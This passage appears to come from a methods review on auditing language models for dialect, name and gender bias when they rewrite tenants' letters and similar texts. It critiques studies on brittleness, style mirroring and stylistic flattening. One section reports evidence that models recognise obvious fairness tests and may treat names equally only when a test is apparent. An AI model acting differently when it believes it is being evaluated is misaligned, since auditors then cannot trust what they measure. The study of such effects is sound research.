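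The larger penalty is much less certain than the smaller one. Its standard error was around 4 points, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 before the correction, and only one of the four main estimates was significant at the 5% level. The estimated spread was 15 to 37% larger for Black names, but this difference could also be due to chance. An auditor who plans to use the correction needs about 36 times as many applications to offset a standard error six times as large.

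Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to all ten field experiments they could find with suitable data. The evidence of discrimination remained after correction in the four housing studies. In the labour market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the correction is imprecise.

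### Where the objection applies to rewriting

Unequal spread matters little when the outcome is a score. If politeness averages 5 for both groups, the gap is zero however widely the scores vary. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes, such as the prices that car dealers quote. An auditor should therefore analyse the scores themselves instead of counting how many letters score above a cutoff. Unequal spread can still distort the gap if the scale has a maximum. If many letters reach the top score of 7, the limit cuts off more high scores in the more variable group and lowers that group's average.

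The objection is also weak for the signature test. An employer who reads a short résumé has to guess at what it leaves out, and may guess differently for different groups. A chatbot that edits identical messages signed "Emily" and "Lakisha" has all the text it needs, and the text can't vary more under one name than under the other. The names may still differ in how strongly they suggest a group.

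Dialect pairs are more prone to unequal variation because of translation drift. If some AAE versions come out more formal than their base texts and others less formal, the two halves would pass a comparison of averages even though the AAE drafts varied more. The model may add to this difference. The three models that Kondapally and colleagues tested all rated AAE tweets less consistently than SAE tweets when asked to rate them again. On a consistency scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.71 for its intelligence ratings of SAE tweets and 0.56 for those of AAE tweets.

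If an outcome has to be yes or no, the auditor can try several pass marks. A bias that lowers every AAE letter's score by the same amount reduces the AAE pass rate at every mark. If the AAE scores are only more spread out, with the same average, the pass rate falls at low marks and rises at high ones.

Neumark regards a gap caused by unequal spread as largely an artefact, because researchers give all their applicants similar qualifications while real applicants vary widely. Unequal spread is a greater concern in rewriting. If AAE drafts lead to more excellent letters and also more bad ones, the excellent letters don't help a tenant who receives a bad one. An auditor should report unequal spread as a difference in reliability, separately from any difference in the average.

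### Sensitivity to any small change

A model is brittle if trivial changes to its input greatly change its output. If a brittle model writes different letters for Emily and Lakisha, it might also have written a different one for Claire.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested for this in hiring software. Four embedding models ranked résumés by their similarity to job advertisements. The researchers then changed the first name on a résumé that had reached the top of the list, and checked whether it stayed there. Their measure, exclusion, is the share of résumés that drop out:

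$$\text{exclusion}_n = \frac{\text{top-}n\text{ résumés that leave the top } n \text{ after the change}}{n}$$

Changing the gender or ethnicity that a name suggested removed 46% of the top five résumés on average. Swapping names within a group, such as one white woman's name for another's, removed résumés at very similar rates, so the 46% figure alone does not show severe discrimination. Changes unrelated to names also removed résumés, though usually fewer. Replacing line breaks with spaces made one model, mistral-embed, drop 73% of its top five, more than it dropped after name changes. Swapping ten letters for their neighbours on the keyboard also removed many résumés.

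Exclusion counts magnify small effects because, when many résumés suit an advertisement almost equally well, a tiny change in similarity can move one past several others. They also don't show which group does better, so the direction has to come from a separate comparison. For mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed 63% of the top-five résumés out of the top five, while the reverse change pushed out 28%. General brittleness would produce about as many exclusions both ways, so this model probably favoured men's names. The other three models excluded more résumés when a woman's name became a man's.

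The study also had six language models summarise résumés, which is closer to rewriting. The researchers scored the summaries on reading ease, reading time, positive tone, subjectivity and regard for the candidate, and counted how often the average score differed significantly between groups. Gender made almost no difference in any model. Ethnicity made a difference in five of the six, most often in Mixtral 8x7B, where 17% of tests were significant. The researchers tested the effects of same-group names, spacing and typos only on the rankings, so we don't know how much these changes would have affected the summaries. But brittleness is a less likely explanation here, because random reactions to individual names should mostly cancel out when averaged over 100 names per group.

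An auditor of rewriting can add same-group name swaps and harmless edits, such as "2-bedroom" for "two-bedroom", to the control versions for typos and informality. Suppose two rewrites of an unchanged message differ by 0.48 points on average. The difference rises to 0.60 when Emily is changed to Claire and 0.62 when Emily is changed to Lakisha. The name affects the rewrites, but changing the implied ethnicity has hardly any more effect than changing the name within one group. The auditor still has to check the signed gap, which is the average difference with its direction included, because the changes from Emily to Lakisha could mostly go in one direction while those from Emily to Claire cancel out.

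Brittleness can also produce a signed gap if an audit uses only one name per group, or if all the AAE drafts share an accidental feature, such as having no line breaks because the translators' software removed them.

Seshadri and colleagues point out that brittleness doesn't make unequal outcomes less harmful to the people affected. But it does change the remedy, because training a model to ignore ethnicity might not help if the model would react to any unfamiliar name.

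### Copying the style of the draft

Mirroring means that a model matches the style of its input. Kondapally and colleagues start from the observation that word choice, tone and grammar in a query shape a model's response. Rewriting requires some copying, because the model has to build the letter from the tenant's draft. A draft that opens with "Hi" may become a friendly letter, and one that opens with "Dear Mr Evans" may become a stiff one, regardless of who wrote them.

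Mirroring can explain a gap in the dialect test. If the AAE drafts are more casual than the SAE drafts, a model that copies casualness will return more casual letters to AAE speakers, even if it treats equally casual SAE drafts the same way. Mirroring can't explain a gap in the signature test if the drafts are identical except for the name.

To test for this, the auditor writes drafts at several levels of formality in each dialect and measures how far the rewrites follow:

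$$F_{\text{rewrite}} = a + m\,F_{\text{draft}} + b\,D$$

Here $F$ is formality, $D$ is 1 for AAE and 0 for SAE, $m$ is the strength of mirroring, and $b$ is the difference between dialects that mirroring doesn't explain. Suppose SAE drafts with formality scores of 3, 4 and 5 become letters that score 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0. Each extra point in the draft adds half a point to the letter, so $m$ is 0.5. An AAE draft that scores 3 should then become a letter that scores 5.0. If such letters average 4.7, $b$ is −0.3. If an audit compared these AAE drafts with SAE drafts that score 4, the gap would be 0.8 points, and mirroring would explain 0.5 of them.

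The result depends on who scores the drafts. Language models tend to label AAE text unprofessional even when it has the same content as an SAE text. If such a judge scored the AAE drafts 2 instead of 3, the formula would predict a score of 4.5 for the letters, and mirroring would seem to explain the whole gap. AAE speakers should rate the drafts and distinguish casual wording from AAE grammar.

Another test keeps the draft the same and changes only the request. The tenant could put "Can you make this more professional?" or "This need to sound more professional, can you fix it?" above the same message. If the letters differ, the model is responding to how the user talks to it. Similar letters would suggest that any gap between letters written from different drafts comes from the drafts themselves.

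The auditor can also ask for a specific style, such as "formal business English". This should weaken mirroring because the request gives the model a style to use instead of the draft's. Any gap that remains needs another explanation. Mirroring may explain why a casual draft leads to a casual letter, but it doesn't explain why the model drops the sister's working hours or changes "usually" to "always", so changes like these are better evidence of bias than differences in style.

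A gap may still be a problem even if it arises because the model mirrors the style of each draft. A tenant who asked the model to keep her voice would want mirroring. But if she asked for a professional letter and got a casual one, she received worse help than a neighbour whose draft was already formal. If AAE speakers are more often in that position, the model serves them worse as a group.

### Rating, ranking and the form of the question

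How auditors ask for a judgment may explain some of the conflicting results about bias in AI decisions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated one appeal at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked several together.

Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. Some prompts contained appeals identical except for the name, and others mixed names with different stories. When the models divided $10,000 among the appeals, the disparity by race was $36 in the obvious tests and $121 in the disguised ones. Models mostly split the money equally when only the names differed, possibly because they detected a test of bias.

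Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each field had 12 profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 names covering four ethnic groups and two genders. The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four profiles with ties allowed. The main test, which they fixed in advance, was whether the difference between Black and white job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking.

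The change between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered four demographic contrasts in three fields and three formats, was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

There may still be a small advantage for Black names in the ratings. In hiring it was 0.047 points, about half of the 0.090 that Lukk found for aid. In lending it was 0.045, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The lending result would be significant as a single test, but not as one of 36. It is stronger evidence of a slight preference than "no surviving contrast" implies, although a difference of 0.045 on a five-point scale would seldom change a decision.

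Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 places in the triage rankings as controls, and recovered estimates of 0.03, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.48, respectively. The estimates rose with the planted sizes, but the two smallest could not be distinguished from zero. The disputed effect, Lukk's largest ranking penalty, was 0.067 places, so these controls don't show that the audit could detect it.

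The equivalence tests, which used Lukk's effects as their margins, are stronger evidence. For ratings in hiring, the data ruled out an advantage above 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. For rankings in hiring, the first estimate was too imprecise, so the researchers added rankings that filled 12,000 more places. The combined data ruled out a penalty above 0.052 places, inside the margin of 0.067. The researchers disclosed that they had seen the first estimate before collecting more data. In lending and triage, the smallest detectable effects for rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the tests could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found.

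Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the appeals or on the requirement to put them in a strict order. The new study dropped that requirement, and its results don't show which explanation is right.

The order of the profiles mattered at least as much as the names. The first profile in a list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Still, if an audit always listed white applicants first, the advantage of coming first could look like racial bias.

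The researchers made a similar mistake when they tested reworded instructions. Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one version, but the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, while those with white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01.

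### Whether models recognise a test

To find out whether the models had noticed the audit, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each one its earlier request in a new conversation and asked about its purpose. In one version the model chose from a list that included a test of fairness. In the other it answered in its own words:

| How the four profiles differed | Tied rankings | Chose "fairness test" from list | Described a fairness test unprompted |
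|---|---|---|---|
| Only in names from different ethnic groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only in minor details such as a hobby, with names from one group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| In quality, with names from different ethnic groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| In quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models clearly recognised the obvious tests. But they also declared ties between profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties between equal applications. A tie could mean that the model suppressed a preference or that it rated identical qualifications equally. The results can't separate these explanations because identical content and a recognisable test always occurred together.

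With the list, models wrongly chose "fairness test" for 74% of rankings in which every name came from the same group, so including that option probably prompted the answer. The unprompted answers suggest that the disguise worked. Both versions measure what a model states about a request afterwards, which may differ from what influenced its decision.

### Side-by-side comparison of dialects

Kondapally and colleagues found that showing a model an SAE tweet and its AAE counterpart together increased its bias against AAE. The type of cue may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that models judge applicants equal when their profiles are otherwise identical. Changing the name on a job application leaves the evidence of ability the same, but changing a tweet's dialect changes its wording, which people often use to judge the traits the researchers asked about, such as articulateness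 and sophistication.

Harvey and colleagues criticised these tweet pairs for differing in more than dialect. In one pair, the AAE tweet had "nite nite" and missing punctuation where the SAE version had "Night night" and full stops. A model rated the AAE tweet 5 out of 5 for incoherence and the SAE tweet 2. Putting the two tweets together makes both spelling and dialect easier to compare, so the increase may not be due to dialect bias alone.

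The comparison between the two formats has other weaknesses. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE tweets when given one at a time, but only 11% of the pairs, so its results in the two formats may cover different tweets. Other versions of LLaMA didn't consistently show more bias when given tweet pairs rather than single tweets if the prompt didn't name the dialects.

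When the researchers named the dialects, the side-by-side gap grew for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. If these models showed less bias whenever a test was obvious, the labels should have shrunk the gap. But the labelled prompt put the SAE tweet first, so a tendency to favour the first text would look like bias towards SAE.

The two studies used different cues and different models, and the dialect study's models were older. The two results do not contradict each other. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their findings may not apply to ethnicity conveyed by dialect, and no experiment has yet tested names and dialects in the same set of formats.

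### From ratings and rankings to rewrites

The sizes of these effects don't transfer to rewriting, because a rating is a single number, while a letter involves dozens of choices about greeting, tone and detail. A model could give Emily and Lakisha the same rating as tenants but produce different letters, or produce matching letters even though it would rank them differently.

A judge that compares two finished letters may favor the one listed first. If the audit can't avoid such comparisons, the auditor should show the judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Listing order doesn't affect the rewriting itself if the auditor sends each draft in its own conversation.

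An ordinary rewriting request also contains little to suggest a test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models never spontaneously described a request with a single profile as a fairness test. A lone message about Maple Street would probably look just as ordinary. Asking for Emily's and Lakisha's letters in the same conversation would make the purpose obvious, and adding "User is a Black woman" to the model's memory might too. The auditor can check for this by showing the model some of the requests afterwards and asking an open question about their purpose.

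An accidental mismatch like the one between names and applications could happen in any audit that analyses only part of its data. Suppose a chatbot edits all of Emily's complaints about the heating but refuses to edit some of Lakisha's. Comparing the edited letters would then set all of Emily's complaints against only Lakisha's easier requests. The auditor should report the refusals and, when either letter in a pair is missing, leave both out of the comparison.

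## What audits have found when dialect or style changes

The dialect test needs matched drafts, a request to edit both, and a comparison of the results. Most experiments so far have included only some of these parts. Work on African American English has measured how models label and continue texts. A study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English measured real edits but included no American expressions for comparison. Work on women's and men's styles used matched requests, but mostly for new documents rather than edits.

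### Labelling and continuing tweets in AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a corpus called REAL-AAE. The corpus is built from tweets that an earlier project had attributed to African American users. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE, producing 17,479 triplets, each with an original tweet, an SAE version and a back-translation.

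In the first test, the models labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral. If dialect makes no difference, a tweet and its SAE version should get the same label. A mismatch could also come from translation drift, but meaning lost on the way into SAE would probably be missing from the back-translation too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* therefore counts only tweets whose original and back-translation get the same label. It calls the measure conditional Dialect Group Invariance:

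$$\text{cDGI} = \Pr\left(y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{SAE}} \mid y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{back}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the label a model gives to each version. A score of 1 would mean that switching to SAE never changed the label. Scores ranged from 0.87 for Gemma-3 down to 0.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, so switching dialect changed the label for 13% to 48% of these tweets. The main results exclude back-translations that AAE speakers found unnatural.

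The low scores look like severe dialect bias, but they may have another cause. A model that labelled tweets at random would score about one third, because agreeing with itself once by luck wouldn't make it agree again. The published figures allow a rough check. Llama gave all three versions the same label 27.8% of the time, and its cDGI without the naturalness filter was 0.561. Dividing the first by the second shows that it gave both AAE versions the same label only about half the time. The same calculation for each model gives:

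| Model | Same label for AAE and SAE | Same label for both AAE versions (estimated) | cDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 85% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 81% | 94% | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 80% | 91% | 0.82 |
| Phi-3 | 78% | 97% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 46% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 50% | 0.53 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama changed their labels about as often between two AAE versions of a tweet as between AAE and SAE versions. Much of their apparent dialect bias may therefore be sensitivity to any rewording. In the other four models, switching to SAE changed the label at least twice as often as rewording the tweet in AAE did, which is better evidence that dialect affects the labels.

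In the second test, the researchers cut each tweet in two and measured how well the models predicted an AAE or SAE ending. All six models predicted the SAE ending better, even when the opening was in AAE.

This shows that the models don't fully adapt to a writer's dialect, but grammar may not be the reason. Gemini wrote the SAE endings in tidy standard spelling, while people wrote the AAE ones with spellings such as "Upp" for "up". A model that predicts tidy or machine-written text more easily would favour the SAE endings for that reason alone. Casual SAE endings written by people would have helped separate these explanations.

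The models also chose between the two endings in a multiple-choice test. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the AAE openings, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending 60% of the time. Only Gemma-3 chose the AAE ending more often, at 63%, but its rate was 43% on a separate set of 2,000 tweets. The results also depended on where the researchers cut the tweets. A different cut raised Phi-4's choice of AAE endings from 40% to 60%, and each of the six models chose AAE more than half the time with at least one other cut. The researchers explain that a mismatched ending can repeat or lack a word where the halves join, which makes it ungrammatical, so models tend not to choose it. The multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that models generally favor SAE, or that Gemma-3 is an exception. The researchers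 rely mainly on the prediction test, whose results barely changed with the cut.

All six models preferred SAE most strongly when the AAE tweet contained clause-level constructions, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". The preference was weaker for tweets with markers such as habitual *be*. In the landlord message, "We don't have no pets" might therefore trigger a stronger preference for SAE than "she be at work until six". Negative concord is also common in other vernacular dialects, so this reaction isn't specific to AAE. Tweets that contain it may also differ from other tweets in other ways, which an auditor could rule out as causes by changing one marker at a time.

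Neither test asked a model to edit text. A model that predicts "We have no pets" might still leave "We don't have no pets" alone when told to fix only typos, and a model with no preference for SAE might switch to it when asked for a professional letter. Deas and colleagues came closer to testing rewriting when they had models convert texts between AAE and mainstream English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) summarises their result as a routine failure to preserve the meaning and tone of AAE input. But the models were told to change the dialect, so the experiment can't show whether a model would also change it when asked only to polish a draft.

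### Edits to Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

Navneet and colleagues measured editing by having five small open-weight models rewrite 1,490 texts under each of three instructions, which produced 22,350 rewrites. The texts came from emails, social media and news. Of these, 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean, 89 in Nigerian and 539 in American. One instruction asked for more professional and grammatical text, and another for better clarity and grammar. The third also asked the model to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions".

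Under the first instruction, the models removed these shares of the markers on the researchers' list:

| Type of marker | Example | Occurrences in the texts | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Kindly", "Respected sir" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" | 260 | 37.1% |

Correcting grammar can't explain why politeness markers fared worst. Changing "Kindly" to "Please" in a tenant's message that says "Kindly let me know when I can visit" doesn't make the sentence more grammatical. Navneet and colleagues suggest that politeness markers are vulnerable because they express a relationship and add little to the literal content, so a model can remove them and still preserve the facts. But the result may depend on a few common expressions. The list has only 33 politeness markers, and if "kindly" accounts for many of the 198 occurrences,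 the 71.5% figure mostly reflects what happens to that word.

The combined figure for the three types is 53.1%, while the paper's headline figure is 10.26%. The headline figure covers all three instructions, but that explains little of the difference, because the average for the first instruction alone is 11.56%. Most of the difference probably arises because the paper averages over texts and counts those without markers as zero (see the section on scoring), so 53.1% is the better guide to whether a marker survives. The headline figure also doesn't match the average of the results for the three instructions, which is 9.7%. The paper also states that every selected text had at least one marker, but the three non-American varieties have 951 texts and only 624 markers.

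Erasure also varied between models, from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B, averaged over texts. The researchers suggest that Qwen's training included more varieties of English. But Qwen's replies were the least similar in meaning to the originals, averaging 0.59 compared with Mistral's 0.86. If Qwen sometimes quoted the draft and commented on it, its replies would keep the dialect markers and still score low on similarity. An auditor should read a sample of replies to check that they are rewrites before crediting a model with preserving dialect.

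Asking the models to preserve regional expressions lowered the average erasure from 11.56% to 8.21%, a reduction of 29%. If the pooled figure fell by the same proportion, the models would still have removed about 38% of markers. Some of Mistral's improvement was false preservation, in which a marker remains but no longer serves its function.

The study's largest gap is its lack of a comparison group. It includes American texts but doesn't list American expressions such as "touch base", "circle back" or "just a heads-up", so it can't show how often the models remove them. If the models removed 70% of comparable American politeness formulas, the 71.5% would show that they flatten everyone's style, but if they removed 20%, it would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. An auditor could test this by pairing expressions from each variety that serve the same purpose and are similarly formal.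 "Kindly let me know" might pair with "Just let me know", for example. Speakers of both varieties, whether AAE and SAE or Indian and American English, could check that the paired expressions are equally suitable for a letter to a landlord.

### Styles associated with women and men

A writing style can be associated with a group without being a separate dialect. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested features that linguists have found more often in women's English than in men's, including hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" in place of "I". The study used 427 real chatbot requests: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once to add these features and once to remove them. Four models then answered both versions.

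For emails and job applications, the women-associated requests generally got replies with shorter words and easier sentences. GPT-4's replies were also less formal. Its emails scored 60.2 for the women-associated requests and 63.1 for the men-associated ones on a formality measure that compares the number of nouns and related words with the number of verbs and pronouns. Its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7, respectively. Politeness and confidence didn't differ significantly. Only GPT-4 wrote significantly shorter emails in reply to the women-associated requests.

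It isn't clear that a reader would notice these differences. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters, and it usually rated the writers equally competent. Otherwise, it favoured the men-associated version 25 times and the women-associated version 11 times. That difference is statistically significant (McNemar's test statistic = 5.4), but competence was one of four questions about the writer, and GPT-4 was judging text it had written itself.

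The researchers also tested whether the models were mirroring the style of the request. They found that a request's complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the same measure of the reply, and concluded that simple mirroring can't account for the differences. This goes too far, because replies vary for many reasons, and a request's style can explain little of that variation yet still explain the whole average gap between two versions. The two versions of the email requests differed by 15 points of formality, and the replies by 2.9. If each extra point in the request added 0.19 points to the reply, mirroring would explain the entire gap. A better test would compare women-associated and men-associated requests that are equally formal.

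A second test checked whether the features had carried over into the replies and made them simpler. Replies to women-associated requests contained more hedges, but the features explained only part of the difference in complexity, and only for a few measures.

Some rewrites also changed the request slightly. One student had asked for help writing an email to a professor about a homework grade. In the women-associated version, this became "guide me on how to write" the email, which invites advice as well as a draft. In another example, "Let's compose an email together" got a reply that opened with friendly remarks before the draft. If the scores covered such remarks, a reply could seem less formal even if the email itself was just as formal. Raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests kept the original task, but a small shift from a draft to advice could still affect the scores.

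Raters also found the women-associated requests less realistic, scoring them 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated ones. The women-associated requests for emails averaged nine hedges each, far more than most people would use. The experiment therefore shows that models react when these features are used heavily, and it probably overstates the effect a typical woman would experience.

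To compare style with an explicit gender cue, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common woman's or man's name to each request. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity, but most of the differences between styles appeared again in emails and job applications. Names could still have a small effect. In the women-associated style, emails averaged 193 words with a woman's name and 210 with a man's, and Van Koevering and Field didn't test whether such differences were small enough to ignore.

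If models wrote more simply because they inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too, so a reaction to the style itself fits the results better. Van Koevering and Field suggest that style may act as a proxy for gender, partly because they could detect both style and the name's gender most accurately at the same stage of one model's processing. But they also describe the two signals as largely separate, so this is weak evidence that the model connects them. Even a model that ignored gender could give women worse results on average if they used the style more often.

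Most of the requests were for a new document, though some were to improve an existing one. A model writing an email from a one-line request gets most of its clues about style from that request. When it edits the message about Maple Street, it also has the tenant's draft to work from, so the wording of "Could we maybe make this a bit more professional?" might have less influence on the result.

### Uniform flattening and unequal treatment

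A model can remove much of a person's style without treating any group differently. When van Nuenen asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve personal stories, all three used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words, and more commas and dashes. The stories also became more alike. Claude, for example, reduced the variation between stories on 78% of 58 style measures.

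The size of the change depended on where a story started. Transcripts of spoken stories lost many contractions, with an effect of 1.15 standard deviations. The effect was 0.53 for Reddit posts and only 0.11 for written recollections, which were already more formal. This is what would happen if the models pulled every story towards the same style:

$$F_{\text{rewrite}} = F_{\text{draft}} + k\,(T - F_{\text{draft}})$$

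Here $F$ is formality, $T$ is the target, and $k$ is the share of the distance to the target that the model covers. This formula is equivalent to the mirroring formula from the previous section, with $k = 1 - m$. In that section's example, SAE drafts that scored 3, 4 and 5 each moved halfway to a target of 7. The model applied the same rule to every draft, but the most casual one changed by two points and the most formal by one.

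If AAE speakers' drafts start further from the target, this rule will change them more. To find out whether the model also treats AAE differently, an auditor has to compare AAE and SAE drafts that start at the same distance. In the same example, AAE drafts became letters that scored 0.3 points lower than those from equally formal SAE drafts, which is unequal treatment. Changing casual drafts more is not unequal treatment, but it can still be unfair because the choice of target determines whose English is edited most.

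Authorship tests measure flattening in individual writers. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained software on people's earlier writing and tested whether it could still identify them after a small language model had rewritten their messages for clarity and professionalism. They also used a model built to recognise authors by style, which gave these results:

| Texts | Authors | Identified before rewriting | Identified after rewriting |
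|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Workplace emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The journalists remained identifiable because each covered a particular subject, which rewriting preserved. Their use of common function words, such as "the" and "of", still became less distinctive. Rewriting by GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model had similar effects on blogs and emails. Malik and Awan use "IER" for the fall in the share of authors identified. Navneet and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their identity erasure rate, an unrelated measure.

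Malik and Awan didn't compare groups, so their results can't show whether some writers lose more of their style than others. An auditor could calculate the loss separately for AAE and SAE writers, but the mix of writers could skew the comparison. If a test included two AAE speakers among 48 SAE speakers, the software could identify those two largely by their dialect, so they would have more identifiable style to lose than the others. Comparing AAE speakers only with one another would avoid this problem.

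### Whether the target favours a group

Some researchers have tested whose style the models move towards. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to predict writers' native languages from research abstracts, treating British and American English as separate languages. They had to infer the writers' backgrounds from names and workplaces. After GPT-4o rewrote abstracts from papers published up to 2015, the share of British abstracts that one classifier recognised fell from 56% to 11%, while the share of American abstracts it recognised rose from 70% to 77%.

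Utami and Sasano interpret this as a pull towards American English. The fall for British authors suggests that rewriting removed distinctive features, but it is less certain that the text became more American. The published rates imply that the classifier labelled about 58 of the 400 abstracts American before rewriting and 114 afterwards, but the number labelled Korean also rose, from about 47 to 86. For papers from 2023 to 2025, it labelled about 168 of the 400 rewrites Korean and only 97 American. GPT-4o probably doesn't write like a Korean speaker. Because the classifier had to assign one of eight labels, it may have given texts in an unfamiliar style whichever label fitted least badly. Counting spellings such as "colour" and "color" before and after rewriting would test for a shift towards American English more directly.

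The same problem affects a study of personal traits. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite texts by people whose age, gender or politics they knew. Classifiers trained on the originals did worse on the rewrites. On gender, their average score fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where guessing would score about 0.50. Their mistakes more often classed writers as male, older and Democrats than the reverse. If models do move texts towards an older man's style, women and younger people would lose more of their own style, because theirs differs more to begin with. But these classifiers, too, were trained only on unedited writing and may have had a default answer for polished text.

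Sourati and colleagues also found that rewriting usually made texts more alike in complexity, reducing the variation by 21 to 50% where the change was significant. Complexity varied more after Llama 3 corrected the grammar of scientific abstracts, though this increase could be due to chance. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that every model and instruction makes style more uniform.

People may also adopt a model's style as they write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people in India and the United States four short writing tasks, including an email asking a boss for leave. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions helped both Indians and Americans write faster, but the Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and their writing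 became more like the Americans' writing. The model often suggested pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. A model has less opportunity to do this when it edits a draft, because the draft already contains the content.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indian participants modified suggestions in significantly more tasks, 63.5% compared with 59.4%. This difference is much less certain than reported. The researchers drew 100 random samples from the same tasks and treated the results as 100 new observations, much like an auditor who counts repeated runs as new messages. Within each group, the results varied by more than 4 points from sample to sample, so the gap of about 4 points between groups could easily be due to chance.

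### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

Asking the model to avoid flattening has only partly worked. When van Nuenen asked for improvements that preserved the author's voice, the average effect on style fell by 32%. Contractions mostly survived, but first-person pronouns declined almost as much as they did without that request. In Malik and Awan's study, rewriting with a similar instruction still removed most of the style that their author-recognition model relied on.

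Adjusting a model's internal calculations may work better than adding examples to the prompt, though ordinary chatbot users can't do it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this by shifting the calculations in a direction that distinguished AAE from SAE. After an AAE opening, the adjusted models chose the AAE ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often, compared with 5 to 10 points when the prompt included examples of matching dialects. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from an adjusted model. They preferred the adjusted model's dialect in 73% of judgements and the original's in 10%, and found the AAE exaggerated in 5% of the adjusted continuations and 35% of the originals.

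An instruction to keep the writer's voice could also create a gap by preserving one dialect better than another. Suppose it keeps 80% of the contractions in casual SAE drafts but only 40% of the dropped copulas and habitual *be*s in AAE drafts. An auditor can test for this by sending both tenants' drafts about Maple Street with and without "keep my voice" and comparing how much the instruction helps each tenant.

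## What audits have found when only the identity cue changes

When two inputs differ only in an identity cue, grammar and translation can't explain a gap between the outputs. Few audits that use such pairs have tested rewriting. In one, models rewrote human-written texts. In another, researchers replayed real ChatGPT requests, some of which asked for rewriting. The other audits tested related tasks: summarising résumés, commenting on essays, giving career advice and composing résumés from questionnaires.

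### Gender that appears in the rewrite

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested whether models change or invent the gender of people mentioned in a text. They had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short texts, averaging 66 words. Each text is about one person, whom the writer identifies by a name, occupation, title or family term and then refers to as "he", "she" or "they", or without pronouns. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier.

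The researchers scored the 2,560 rewrites by how they handled gender. A rewrite may use pronouns that match the gender cues in the original, gender-neutral pronouns, or no pronouns. It may not add a gendered pronoun, which they call gendering, or change the gender of a noun or pronoun, which they call misgendering. In the landlord message, a model may keep "she" for the tenant's sister, but calling a roommate of unstated gender "he" would break the rule.

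When the original text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in under 5% of rewrites. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender. Gemini, for example, turned a social worker of unstated gender into "the nice lady". If the noun carried a gender stereotype, the added gender always matched it, so nurses became "she" and doctors became "he". With neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

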